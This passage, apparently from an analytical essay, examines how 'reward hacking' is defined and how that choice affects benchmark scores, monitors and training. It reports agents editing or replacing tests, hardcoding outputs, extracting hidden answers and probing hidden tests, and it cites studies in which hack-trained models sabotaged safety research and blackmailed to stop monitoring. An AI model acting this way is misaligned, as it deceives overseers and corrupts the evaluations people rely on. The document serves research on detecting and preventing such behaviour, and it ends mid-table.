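When language models tried to find the hacks, they often called a conversation honest because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also tended to treat badly structured code as poor engineering rather than hacking, and clearer instructions didn't change this. Deshpande and colleagues count these verdicts as errors, and some clearly are, since the user may have failed to notice the hack. But people also disagree about acceptance, openness and the reason for a flaw when they define an exploit, so some of the measured errors may be differences over the definition.

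Other disagreements reflect inconsistent labelling rather than different definitions. The three best models agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.81. When the researchers ran the same model three times, its verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on average, so switching models changed the verdicts about as much as running the same model again. Repeated runs matched perfectly on some kinds of hack, but only 70.0% of the time on style manipulation, such as padding code with comments, and 57.1% of the time on runtime manipulation. A change of verdict under the same instructions probably doesn't reflect a change of definition, so low agreement is weak evidence that a word covers several concepts.

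### Usable rules that differ

High agreement is also weak evidence that a word expresses a single concept. Two people asked to pick out everything in a toy box that is either red or square would agree almost perfectly, although a red ball and a blue cube have no relevant feature in common. Similarly, two labellers could apply a long list of sets of criteria, each sufficient for the label "exploit", and reach a kappa close to 1. Agreement under a shared labelling rule shows that people can use the rule. We would have to compare it with other reasonable rules to find out whether it captures what everyone means by "exploit".

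The benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues drew on had different rules for minor breaches of a task's constraints and for failed and abandoned exploits. Three people therefore reviewed every run again under one specification instead of relying on the original labels.

The rules in the studies above differ in similar ways. The table shows whether a run counts as an exploit under each rule. Jiang and colleagues used two rules, one for attempts and one for successful exploits.

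| What happened | *BAITBENCH* | Jiang and colleagues, attempts | Jiang and colleagues, successes | Ludwig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted a shortcut that failed | Unclear | Yes | No | As an attempt |
| The agent tried a shortcut, dropped it and submitted honest work | No | No | No | As an attempt |
| The submission contained a shortcut but also solved the real problem | Unclear | Yes | No | As a success, if the shortcut helped |

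Two entries are unclear because the instructions for the *BAITBENCH* judges conflict. They defined reward hacking as getting a high score without tracking the intended objective, but also told the judges to flag any submission that embodied an exploit. A shortcut that fails gets no high score, and a submission that contains both a shortcut and a real solution may still track the objective. The judges could still agree very often because the planted shortcuts rarely produced such cases.

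Labelling rules can also combine several criteria. The rule that Ludwig and colleagues used allowed an agent to list a project's branches unless its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Two people might agree about every run under this rule without having a view on whether the boundary or the intention matters more.

### The same runs under two definitions

Jiang and colleagues labelled the same runs in two ways, which allows a rare direct comparison of definitions. A run counts as an attempt if the final files show test tampering, hardcoded outputs, special branches for the visible tests, or some other way of bypassing the evaluation. It counts as a successful exploit if it also passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. The agent could edit the test file in only one of the two set-ups. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts for the runs they set aside for testing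 detectors.

| Set-up | Runs | Attempts | Successful exploits | Kappa between the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can edit the tests | 15,200 | 2,478 | 333 | 0.21 |
| Agent can't edit the tests | 25,352 | 5,466 | 4,385 | 0.86 |

When the agent couldn't edit the tests, about 80% of its attempts succeeded, so the two definitions mostly picked out the same runs. Only 13% succeeded when it could edit them, and in many of the failures the agent emptied the test file and submitted no program. The definitions are the same in both set-ups, so how well they agree depends heavily on what the agent does.

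The difference also affected detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained on each set of labels. They measured how often a detector scored an attempt higher than an honest run on the same problem. Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors that read the model's internal states and were trained on attempts scored the attempt higher at least 96% of the time. Similar detectors trained on successful exploits managed between 13% and 65%, where chance would give 50%, probably because they had learned to treat failed attempts as innocent. The gap was much smaller where the agent couldn't edit the tests.

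A monist can reply that none of this shows there are two concepts of an exploit. The law treats theft and attempted theft differently, but "theft" isn't ambiguous, because attempted theft is an attempt at the same thing. This is a good reply for failed attempts, which make up nearly all of the difference between the two definitions.

It works less well when a shortcut accompanies a correct solution. Jiang and colleagues found 150 such runs in the set-up where the agent couldn't edit the tests, less than 1% of all the shortcuts there. In nearly all of them, the agent's program solved the hidden cases but also had special branches for the visible inputs. As in the example of the edited test with correct code, the agent took a shortcut it didn't need. In Gomez's study of agents working with faulty tests, 70 of the 193 runs that counted as hacking had edited tests and a correct solution. If the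 stricter rule excludes those 70 runs, its agreement with the looser rule is a kappa of about 0.75. These contested cases are more common in Gomez's study because faulty tests give an agent a reason to edit them even when its code is right.

The boundary test would disagree far more sharply with both of Jiang and colleagues' definitions. To get enough shortcuts to study, they told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". Where it couldn't edit the tests, they added that a program could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. When they removed this permission, the agent took a shortcut in only 37 of 4,000 runs. They define a shortcut by whether the designer wanted a general solution, regardless of what the prompt allows. A labeller who checked only whether the agent had broken its instructions would have had no reason to flag any of the 5,466 attempts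 made with the permission in place.

A fair objection is that researchers created this conflict on purpose and that ordinary users seldom invite an agent to cheat. The objection also applies to most of the evidence here, since researchers planted the shortcuts, encouraged them or had a model write them. A better test would start with runs from ordinary use, including surprising but legitimate solutions. Separate groups of labellers would each apply one criterion, such as whether the result served the user's goal or whether the agent had permission, without seeing the other groups' verdicts. If kappa between the groups were high, researchers could usually choose whichever criterion was easiest to check, but if it were low, they would have to say which one they cared about.

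## What a benchmark score loses without a single test

Benchmark makers have to give each model a score, so they can't wait for people to agree about contested runs. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each, and a careful review sorts the runs into four groups.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, nothing forbidden | 60 |
| Correct solution, but the agent did something forbidden, such as editing the tests | 10 |
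| Wrong solution that passed because the check was weak, nothing forbidden | 8 |
| Failed | 22 |

The automatic grader gives the model 78. The score falls to 70 if only correct solutions count, and to 60 if the agent must also have kept to the rules. It would be 68 if forbidden acts were penalized but wrong solutions that passed weak checks still counted. Dropping the 18 disputed runs would leave 60 passes out of 82, or 73%.

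People can agree on what happened in every run and still arrive at these different scores. Someone who only wants working code would reasonably use the 70, while someone who plans to leave the agent unsupervised would use the 60.

The choice of rule can also decide which of two models scores higher. If a second model solves 72 tasks cleanly and fails the other 28, it scores 72 under every rule that keeps all the runs. It loses to the first model if every pass counts, but beats it if only correct solutions count. If the second model had solved only 50 tasks, it would have lost under any rule.

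### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

METR (2026) had a much larger version of this problem in June, when it was trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. The model attempts more than a hundred software tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. Before fitting the curve, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspected reward hacks. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

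METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

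| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates exceed that limit, as does much of the interval around the lowest.

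The estimates differ so widely partly because a time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a set level. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, raising it a little makes the horizon much longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. On eight-hour tasks, it solves 40% honestly and passes another 30% by cheating.

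If cheating counts as failure, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks to 2 to 3 on eight-hour tasks. They fall by a factor of about 1.82 each time the task length doubles and become even at 5 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds on eight-hour tasks are 7 to 3, so they fall by a factor of only about 1.20 per doubling and become even at about 210 hours. Changing the verdict on 30% of the eight-hour runs makes the time horizon about 42 times as long.

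METR's main difficulty was deciding what a run shows about a model's ability when the model extracted the expected answer. Few people would defend doing that, but even a definition of an exploit that everybody accepted wouldn't have settled how to score the run. Counting it as a failure underestimates the model if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving it out would be reasonable if the model had cheated at random, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

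METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So the choice of rule changed the time horizon enormously but apparently had little effect on the judgment that the time horizon was meant to inform.

### Eight changed scores in 2,912 trials

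The rule made almost no difference to the results of *OWE-Bench*, published in November 2026. Fourteen models each attempted its 26 engineering tasks eight times, for 2,912 trials in all. Language models read every trial, and people checked each exploit attempt that the benchmark counted.

The benchmark's makers had one rule for counting exploits and another for scoring trials. An attempt counted as an exploit even if it failed or the agent later undid it, but a trial lost its score only if the exploit reached the work that the benchmark graded.

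They found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Thirty of those trials had already scored zero, and the makers set the other eight to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points out of 100, and no model changed rank.

Six of the eight were contested cases from one task, which was to write a program that turns unfamiliar engineering drawings into editable 3D models. In these cases, the agent's program instead recognised the type of part and returned a stored copy of a public worked example. Agents were allowed to reuse public code, and the makers call this the least clear-cut kind of attempt they counted. How these attempts were classified made little difference to the scores, because the makers had already set the task's zero point at the score such a copy would get. Three of the six were therefore worth nothing anyway, and the other three were worth between 3 and 21 points on that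 task.

The makers also published a list of eleven borderline trials that they did not count. In some, an agent measured its progress with an edited copy of a checking program or briefly edited a local build script. Counting all eleven would raise the share of trials with an attempt from 1.3% to 1.7%.

The lack of a single test would be unlikely to affect the leaderboard much. Each trial makes up 1/208 of a model's average, so changing a perfect score to zero lowers that average by 0.48 points. If all eleven had been perfect trials by the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, it would have lost 5.3 points of its 10.4-point lead. Only models with close scores could plausibly change places, such as Claude Opus 5.5 (41.6) and GPT-6.1 Sol (41.2). The uncertainty in those two scores is much larger than the gap between them, so their order is unreliable anyway.

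Whether copied worked examples count as attempts to cheat matters more to a buyer comparing models' honesty than to one comparing engineering ability, who can ignore the question. Gemini 4 Argon had the most trials with an attempt, 11, followed by Inkling with 10 and Beam 1.0 with 9. If copied examples are excluded, Beam comes first with 9, Argon has 8 and Inkling has 6. Kimi K3.1 goes from 3 to none.

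*OWE-Bench* was less sensitive than METR's evaluation, partly because attempts were rare and most earned nothing. The grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code, so tampering never raised a score. Agents could search only a saved copy of the web that predated the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds behind them. An average over 208 trials also changes only slightly when a few trials change, whereas the point where a nearly flat curve crosses 50% can move much more.

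Better security makes a score depend less on how an exploit is defined. Some dependence remains because reviewers may miss a working exploit, and the run then counts as an ordinary success.

### Grading suspicion instead of deciding

When many runs are contested, evaluators can avoid giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a broken online service. They then used GPT-6 Astra to read each run and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

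A score of at least 0.3 put a run in the attempt tier, a broad category that includes looking for solution files and mostly covers acts that didn't affect the result. A score of at least 0.85 put it in the exploit tier, for example because the agent deliberately arranged a temporary recovery to satisfy the checks instead of making a lasting repair. A run in the exploit tier counted as a successful exploit if it also passed.

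The tiers deal fairly well with failed exploits, because readers who think these should count can look at the exploit tier and those who disagree can look at successful exploits. The tiers are less helpful with milder behaviour, because somebody still had to choose 0.3 and 0.85, and a judge has to decide what deserves a 0.3. Four models scored the same 2,272 runs with the same procedure.

| Judge | Runs scoring at least 0.3 | Runs scoring at least 0.85 |
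|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

A developer could therefore report that 15% or 68% of an agent's runs were suspicious, depending on the judge. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' agreement was poor in some cases, and say that their comparison doesn't show which judge is most accurate. The comparison also leaves out more than 700 runs, mostly because at least one judge refused to score them.

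The judges agreed much more about the order of the runs than about their categories. Opus 5.5 and Astra had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.20 on the categories, but their suspicion scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical order. They mostly agreed about which runs were more suspicious but disagreed about how suspicious a run had to be to fall into a given category. We would expect this under the cluster view if people share a sense of what counts towards an exploit but have no shared threshold. It is modest evidence for that view, since a judge can also be generally harsh without having a different concept. Giving each judge the same set of human-scored runs might bring their thresholds closer together.

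Suspicion scores don't affect whether a run passes *Incident-Arena*. Passing requires that the service recover under continuing traffic, that the repair last, and that the agent change only what the task permits. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent had changed something outside the permitted list. In 57 of these, it had changed the right setting by too much, which could easily be an honest mistake. A correct repair that involved a forbidden change can be denied credit without anyone having to decide whether the agent was exploiting anything.

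### Planting exploits that are easy to detect

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* instead plants exploits that a program can detect. Besides the hidden file containing the solution, some of its text games have a bug in their rules. One version of Wordle, for instance, accepts a guess that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, an agent can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or write to a file that adds text to what the opponent sees.

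Twelve models played 21 games. The table shows how often four of the models used each kind of exploit at least once in a series of three games, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Added text for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
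| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| All twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least often of the twelve models but interfered with its opponent most often. An overall hack rate therefore depends on the mix of exploits the designers planted, even though it is clear which agents used them.

Planting exploits avoids many contested cases because the designers choose what to plant. A program also returns the same result every time, unlike a panel of judges. But it can only detect that an agent opened a file, not whether opening it was illegitimate. The Wordle instructions don't forbid reading other files. The researchers omitted such a rule deliberately, because people who set real tasks rarely list everything an agent may not do. They acknowledge that an agent might open a file out of curiosity, or that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident.

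The researchers could settle most of these cases by telling agents not to hack, because reading the solution after that instruction is hard to excuse. When they did this in a separate experiment with five models, hacking became less common but didn't stop. But adding the instruction means the experiment no longer shows what models do when the instructions don't mention hacking, which is what the researchers most wanted to study.

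The benchmark also reports how often each model wins the games in which it doesn't hack. This win rate resembles METR's estimate that excludes cheating runs, and it has a similar weakness. The researchers found that most models hack more when a game is harder, so the remaining games may be easier than average, and the win rate may overstate the ability of the models that hack most.

### Publishing the rule with the score

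Benchmark makers can also leave the contested cases unsettled and tell readers how they handled them. *EvalSafetyGap* says that a report on reward hacking should state:

- what it counts as one unit, such as a single game or a whole series
- whether the model had a chance to inspect the tests or the scoring code
- how many independent runs there were
- the rule for deciding what was an exploit
- whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed

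The choice of unit can change a hacking rate considerably. If a model hacks in 10% of games, and the games are independent, it will hack at least once in 27% of three-game series. The difference would be smaller for a model that tends to repeat a hack once it has found one, because its hacks would be concentrated in fewer series.

Closing the loophole is the most informative item on the list because it provides new evidence. Suppose, in the 100-run example, the benchmark's makers protected the test files, strengthened the weak check and reran the 18 disputed tasks. The model would probably solve most of the 10 it had solved before and fail most of the 8 it hadn't. Its score would be close to 70, and nobody would need to decide whether editing a test is an exploit. METR could get the data it lacked by repeating the long tasks without access to the hidden answers. The forbidden acts in the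 old runs would still matter, so a careful report would give their number along with the new score.

A published rule can still be the wrong one, and readers can apply a different rule only if they can also see how many runs fall into each group. The four counts in the example are enough to calculate every score from 60 to 78. *OWE-Bench* goes further by releasing the identifiers of its borderline trials and the steps where the disputed acts occurred.

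NIST sorts cheating on evaluations by how the model got its result. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly gives away the answer, as with the copied labels. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, as with the disabled check. This distinction helps a benchmark's makers see whether to protect the answers or repair the grader, but people can still dispute what counts as "improperly" or a "gap" in contested cases. NIST therefore gives its model reviewers separate instructions for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewers can also mark a solution as unintended in addition to giving it a cheating score, so they can record a surprising method without calling it cheating.

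Separate instructions make sense because different tasks permit different things, but they mean that cheating rates from different benchmarks don't measure the same thing. The 1.3% of trials with an attempt in *OWE-Bench*, the 17.2% average hack rate in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and the 15% to 68% of suspicious runs in *Incident-Arena* are very weak evidence of which set of models is more honest. The benchmarks differ in how many exploits were available, whether the unit was one run or three games, and how much an agent had to do before its behaviour counted.

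Comparisons between models on one benchmark are much more reliable if the rule and the judge stay the same. To compare benchmarks, researchers would have to relabel runs from each under one rule, as Zheng and colleagues did for three. Even then, a higher rate might only mean that the benchmark had more loopholes.

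## What training needs from a definition

A training algorithm scores each run or leaves it out, then makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely. A developer who wants to discourage exploits therefore has to decide how to treat each run, usually automatically and thousands of times. Someone comparing benchmark scores can instead look up how many runs people disputed and apply a different rule. Unlike a wrong verdict in an evaluation, a wrong verdict in training changes the model, so later runs contain more of whatever the verdict rewarded.

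### Two ways to get a label wrong

A developer can reward an exploit that the rule misses, or penalize a legitimate solution that the rule catches by mistake. *Steering RL Training* shows the harm each error can do. A small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems with a prompt that mentioned a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. After training with this loophole, the model hacked on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function, which is very close to the edited-test case.

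The researchers then added a monitor to flag suspected hacks. In some runs, they penalized flagged attempts by as much as they rewarded correct solutions. In others, they excluded flagged attempts from training.

A fairly accurate monitor may not be enough. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and the model solves a problem honestly one time in five but can always pass by hacking. If the monitor misclassifies 10% of honest attempts and 10% of hacks, honest attempts earn 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average and hacks earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so training favours neither. If it misclassifies 30% of each, honest attempts earn −0.1 and hacks earn 0.3.

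With perfectly accurate labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. When the researchers flipped some of the labels at random, the models learned less about programming, probably because penalties also fell on legitimate parts of their code. The effect on hacking was less regular than the calculation suggests. Only one penalty run ended with a hacking rate above 20%, and its monitor was 90% accurate, while none of the runs with 70% accurate monitors exceeded that rate. Each condition had only three runs, so chance differences in what the models tried may explain this.

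The kind of errors a monitor makes also matters. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against hacking, though they considerably reduced coding skill.

Random errors do less harm in training than the errors of a bad definition, which are consistent. If a rule never flags some type of exploit, that exploit earns the full point on every attempt, however accurate the rule is overall. If a rule always flags some unusual but legitimate method, a correct solution by that method earns 1 − 1 = 0, no more than an honest failure, so the model gains nothing by using it. Training with a monitor that flagged any code no human programmer would write could eliminate the programming equivalents of Move 37. *Steering RL Training* had no separate category for surprising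 legitimate solutions, so the loss of coding skill it reports reflects all kinds of false alarms.

Even the perfect monitor was perfect only by the researchers' own rule, which required a hack to fail the real tests. A correct solution that replaced the test function therefore kept its full reward. With screening, such solutions became more common, and some hacks appeared too, although the monitor had removed every hack from the training signal. Someone judging one finished run might reasonably excuse a needless edit to the tests, but a developer has an extra reason to discourage it, because the habit can lead to hacks that nobody would excuse.

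Training can also make a rule that worked at the start less reliable. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In one of these runs, the model's responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish that the models were learning to evade the monitors.

### A general definition and three local ones

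In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) defined reward hacking as any behaviour that increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward, a general definition close to that of Skalse and colleagues. To measure it, they wrote a separate rule for each of three environments.

| Environment | Task | How the proxy goes wrong | What counts as hacking |
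|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions | Half the questions hint at a wrong answer, and the proxy rewards giving it | Giving the hinted answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond to a user with a delusional idea | The proxy rewards agreement if past chats show that the user trusts AI | Agreeing with a trusting user |
| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases, then criticize each link | The grader reads the criticism and may reject the links because of it | Giving no unqualified self-criticism |

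Biddulph and Carroll left the model's weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to raise the proxy reward. In most versions of the experiment, they also asked the second model to look for hacks. The learned strategy appears in the instructions in plain English. One set, for example, told the model to repeat an earlier answer even if it was wrong. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning and read its written reasoning.

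Biddulph and Carroll chose local definitions because "there is often reasonable ambiguity" about whether a strategy is a hack. Judges told to flag anything suspicious sometimes flagged behaviour that was not the planted exploit. For example, always recommending professional help to a deluded user might look like a hack, but the true reward in that environment gives credit for suggesting that the user talk to a person. Biddulph and Carroll add that this true reward is only a stand-in and that maximizing it would probably be undesirable in practice. Their rule settles the question by stipulation, which keeps the experiment clean, but a company training a real assistant would still have to decide how often it should recommend therapy.

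The local rules don't always match the general definition. In Word Chain, a response without self-criticism counts as hacking even if the grader rejects the chain and the proxy reward is zero.

People could apply the rules fairly consistently. Two annotators each labelled 120 items, using the same instructions as the model judges. The annotators matched each other on 93% of labels (kappa = 0.85) and the judges on 88% (kappa = 0.76). The annotators agreed with each other much less on whether a model's reasoning revealed the flattering strategy (kappa = 0.33 on 15 items). In some of the disputed cases, the reasoning mentioned the user's trust in AI before agreeing with the user, but didn't give that trust as the reason for agreeing.

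For this environment, Biddulph and Carroll had two reasonable definitions of revealing the hack. Under the narrow one, a text had to contain a plan to treat users differently according to how trusting they were. Under the broad one, any plan to agree with a user's belief for reasons other than its truth was enough. They used the broad definition because their measure of hacking also counted models that flattered everybody. Under the narrow definition, a monitor reading the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning caught far fewer hacks, while a monitor reading the optimized instructions caught only slightly fewer. The monitor reading instructions did better under both definitions, by a wider margin under the narrow one.

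They then had a language model delete the descriptions of hacks from the optimized instructions. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common. Some hacking continued because of indirect cues in the instructions. For example, describing the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often.

Biddulph and Carroll had given this editing model the local definition of the hack. When they replaced it with a generic one, about exploiting flaws in the evaluation instead of doing the task well, the results hardly changed in two environments but changed a lot in Word Chain.

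| Word Chain instructions | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Edited with the local definition | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Edited with the generic definition | 0.412 | 43.4% |

With the generic definition, the editing model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". It had not seen the user's request, which explicitly asked for criticism. Without that fact, a person might also take the instruction for a harmless preference about format. The local definition may have worked better mainly because it supplied that fact, rather than because of a flaw in the general concept.

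### How much each method needs someone to define

| Method | What someone has to define | When |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizing or screening runs | Whether each run is an exploit | Throughout training |
| Cleaning the example solutions | Whether each example is an exploit | Once, before training on them |
| Editing learned instructions | The exploit to remove in each environment | After optimization |
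| Forbidding a shortcut in the prompt | The shortcut | Before training |
| Permitting a shortcut in the prompt | The shortcut, or exploits in general | Before training |
| Keeping the model close to a base policy | Ordinary behaviour, but no exploits | Before training |

*Countdown-Code* allows a comparison of several of these on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The task was an arithmetic puzzle. The model could pass without solving it only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after was enough to detect a hack.

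The best method was to clean the data by removing the few example solutions that contained hacks. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other method. Penalties held hacking below 20% while the model kept improving at the puzzles.

Telling the model in the prompt not to change the tests suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, but it also hurt the model's ability to solve the puzzles legitimately. The model ended up solving none with the stricter wording and around 40% with the milder wording. Naming a shortcut in a prompt doesn't require anyone to label runs, but this experiment suggests that training under such a prompt may teach a model something other than honest work. Results from one small model don't establish how common this is. In METR's tests, o3 went on planning hacks in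 most runs despite such instructions, but it hadn't been trained on them.

Penalties are harder to apply to flattery, because comparing files can't detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* covers penalties and other methods in a coding environment and in medical conversations where the reward partly favours sycophancy. The best methods performed about as well as training without the flaw, but imperfect monitoring remained a problem.

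Staying close to a base policy avoids labelling runs, but it discourages good surprises along with bad ones.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Researchers now study deliberately permitting the shortcut. In inoculation prompting, a developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request before anyone uses the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for cases where better oversight would be too expensive. In a toy example from a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with a prompt saying that the model always spoke Spanish. Without the prompt, the model used capitals but answered in English. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour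 everywhere.

This matters because learned hacks can spread to new tasks. After training in *Countdown-Code*, the Qwen model attempted ordinary coding problems it hadn't practised. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% exploited them, up from 3% before any of this training. The model had overridden the checking program on the puzzles, but on the new problems it hardcoded answers to the visible tests.

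The spread can go well beyond coding. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that had learned to hack coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call such broad bad behaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment. A training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented it.

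Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that hacking was the way to pass. They told some models in the training prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour "in this case". They then tested whether the models would, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation. Models that had learned to hack without this permission became clearly more misaligned, while those that had learned with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

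They also tried giving permission in advance. Before the coding practice, they trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The models came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. Yet once these models learned to hack, their combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models without permission. The documents had already raised misalignment on the blackmail test before any hacking, but the difference between the two groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

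In another case, documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results, and models that learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking the existing one between hacking and bad character, but they tested only one model and one training environment.

These results give some support to a definition based on permission. The models trained with the permissive prompt learned to exploit the same tests for the same reward as the models trained without it, but the two groups generalized differently. To predict what a model will learn from a shortcut, a developer should therefore record whether the prompt allowed it.

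But permission doesn't fix the reward. A program that hardcodes its outputs still doesn't solve the problem, even if the prompt allows hardcoding. If permission were enough to stop a solution from being an exploit, a developer could cut the exploit rate to zero by permitting everything, without making the grader any harder to fool.

Permission may not be what reduces misalignment. Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, notes that telling a model "You are a malicious evil assistant" during training also reduces it substantially. That prompt explains the bad behaviour without approving of it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, suggest that some of the benefit may come from adding any distinctive prompt, because the model ties the behaviour to the prompt's presence. The invented documents expressed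 plenty of approval but didn't help. On this evidence, whether the prompt accounts for the behaviour at the time matters more than whether anyone regards the behaviour as legitimate.

Inoculation is also unreliable. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. *Steering RL Training* measured hacking, not wider misalignment, and found that some inoculated models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost constantly. The most protective prompt described the exact loophole, but it also harmed coding performance the most. In its account of the method, Anthropic warns that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. So a developer who permits exploits still has to define them, because a vague prompt may fail and a precise one requires knowing the loophole.

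### Whether local definitions are enough

A local definition is usually enough for a known loophole in one environment, and often better than a general one. For example, checking whether a file has changed doesn't require a theory of exploits. But someone has to find the loophole before they can define it, and Deshpande and colleagues list 54 kinds of hack from coding alone. A rule against editing the checker would also have missed the hardcoding that the *Countdown-Code* model started using on new problems.

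However, a rule against one kind of exploit can also reduce others. The hacks on the *Countdown-Code* puzzles all involved editing files, and penalizing them also reduced exploitation on the new coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Nobody had defined or penalized hardcoding during that training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model had learned what exploits have in common. The penalties may just have stopped training from strengthening a general tendency to cheat.

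Clear examples also don't determine which concept a model should learn. In *Countdown-Code*, every run that lost reward had both an edited file and an unsolved puzzle. A model could learn from this not to edit files, or not to pass with a wrong answer. Both rules fit all the penalties, but only the first forbids an agent with correct code from editing a test. The reward function allowed such edits, because a solved puzzle earned full reward whatever happened to the files. A developer who objects to them would have to penalize those runs too.

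To better test whether a model has a general concept, researchers could train it under local rules in several environments and then give it contested cases in new ones. They could vary one feature at a time, such as whether a test was faulty or whether the user had allowed edits, and see which features changed the model's behaviour. If its behaviour depended on which environments it had trained in, its concept would be a product of the developer's choice of environments, and the developer would need to choose them deliberately.

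In the meantime, developers can use a broad definition to look for exploits and narrow ones to train against them. Biddulph and Carroll similarly propose optimizing a model's instructions to reveal flaws in an environment so that people can fix them. Training needs the narrower definitions because a false alarm in a training penalty teaches the model to avoid something useful, while one in a search takes some of a reviewer's time.

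*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that models can learn to game tasks without a flawed reward. If that is right, repairing environments won't remove all cheating. For cases the rules don't cover, a developer can also reward a model for disclosing that it changed a test or couldn't do the task. Disclosure is easier to define than an exploit, and it lets the user decide whether to accept the result.

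## Holding someone to account when the criteria conflict

When an agent discloses that it changed a test, the user has to decide whether to keep the code. They may also wonder whether to trust the agent with another job and whether to complain to the company that trained it. Whether the result should stand, whether the system behaved badly, and who is responsible are separate questions, though people often try to settle all three at once by deciding whether to call the edit an exploit. The responsible party could be the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it to work, or whoever wrote a flawed task.

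Different criteria bear on each question, as the boat and the edited test show.

| Question | The boat | The edited test | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the result stand? | No, because the boat doesn't race | Probably, because the code is correct, though the user should check the test file | Whether the result serves the goal |
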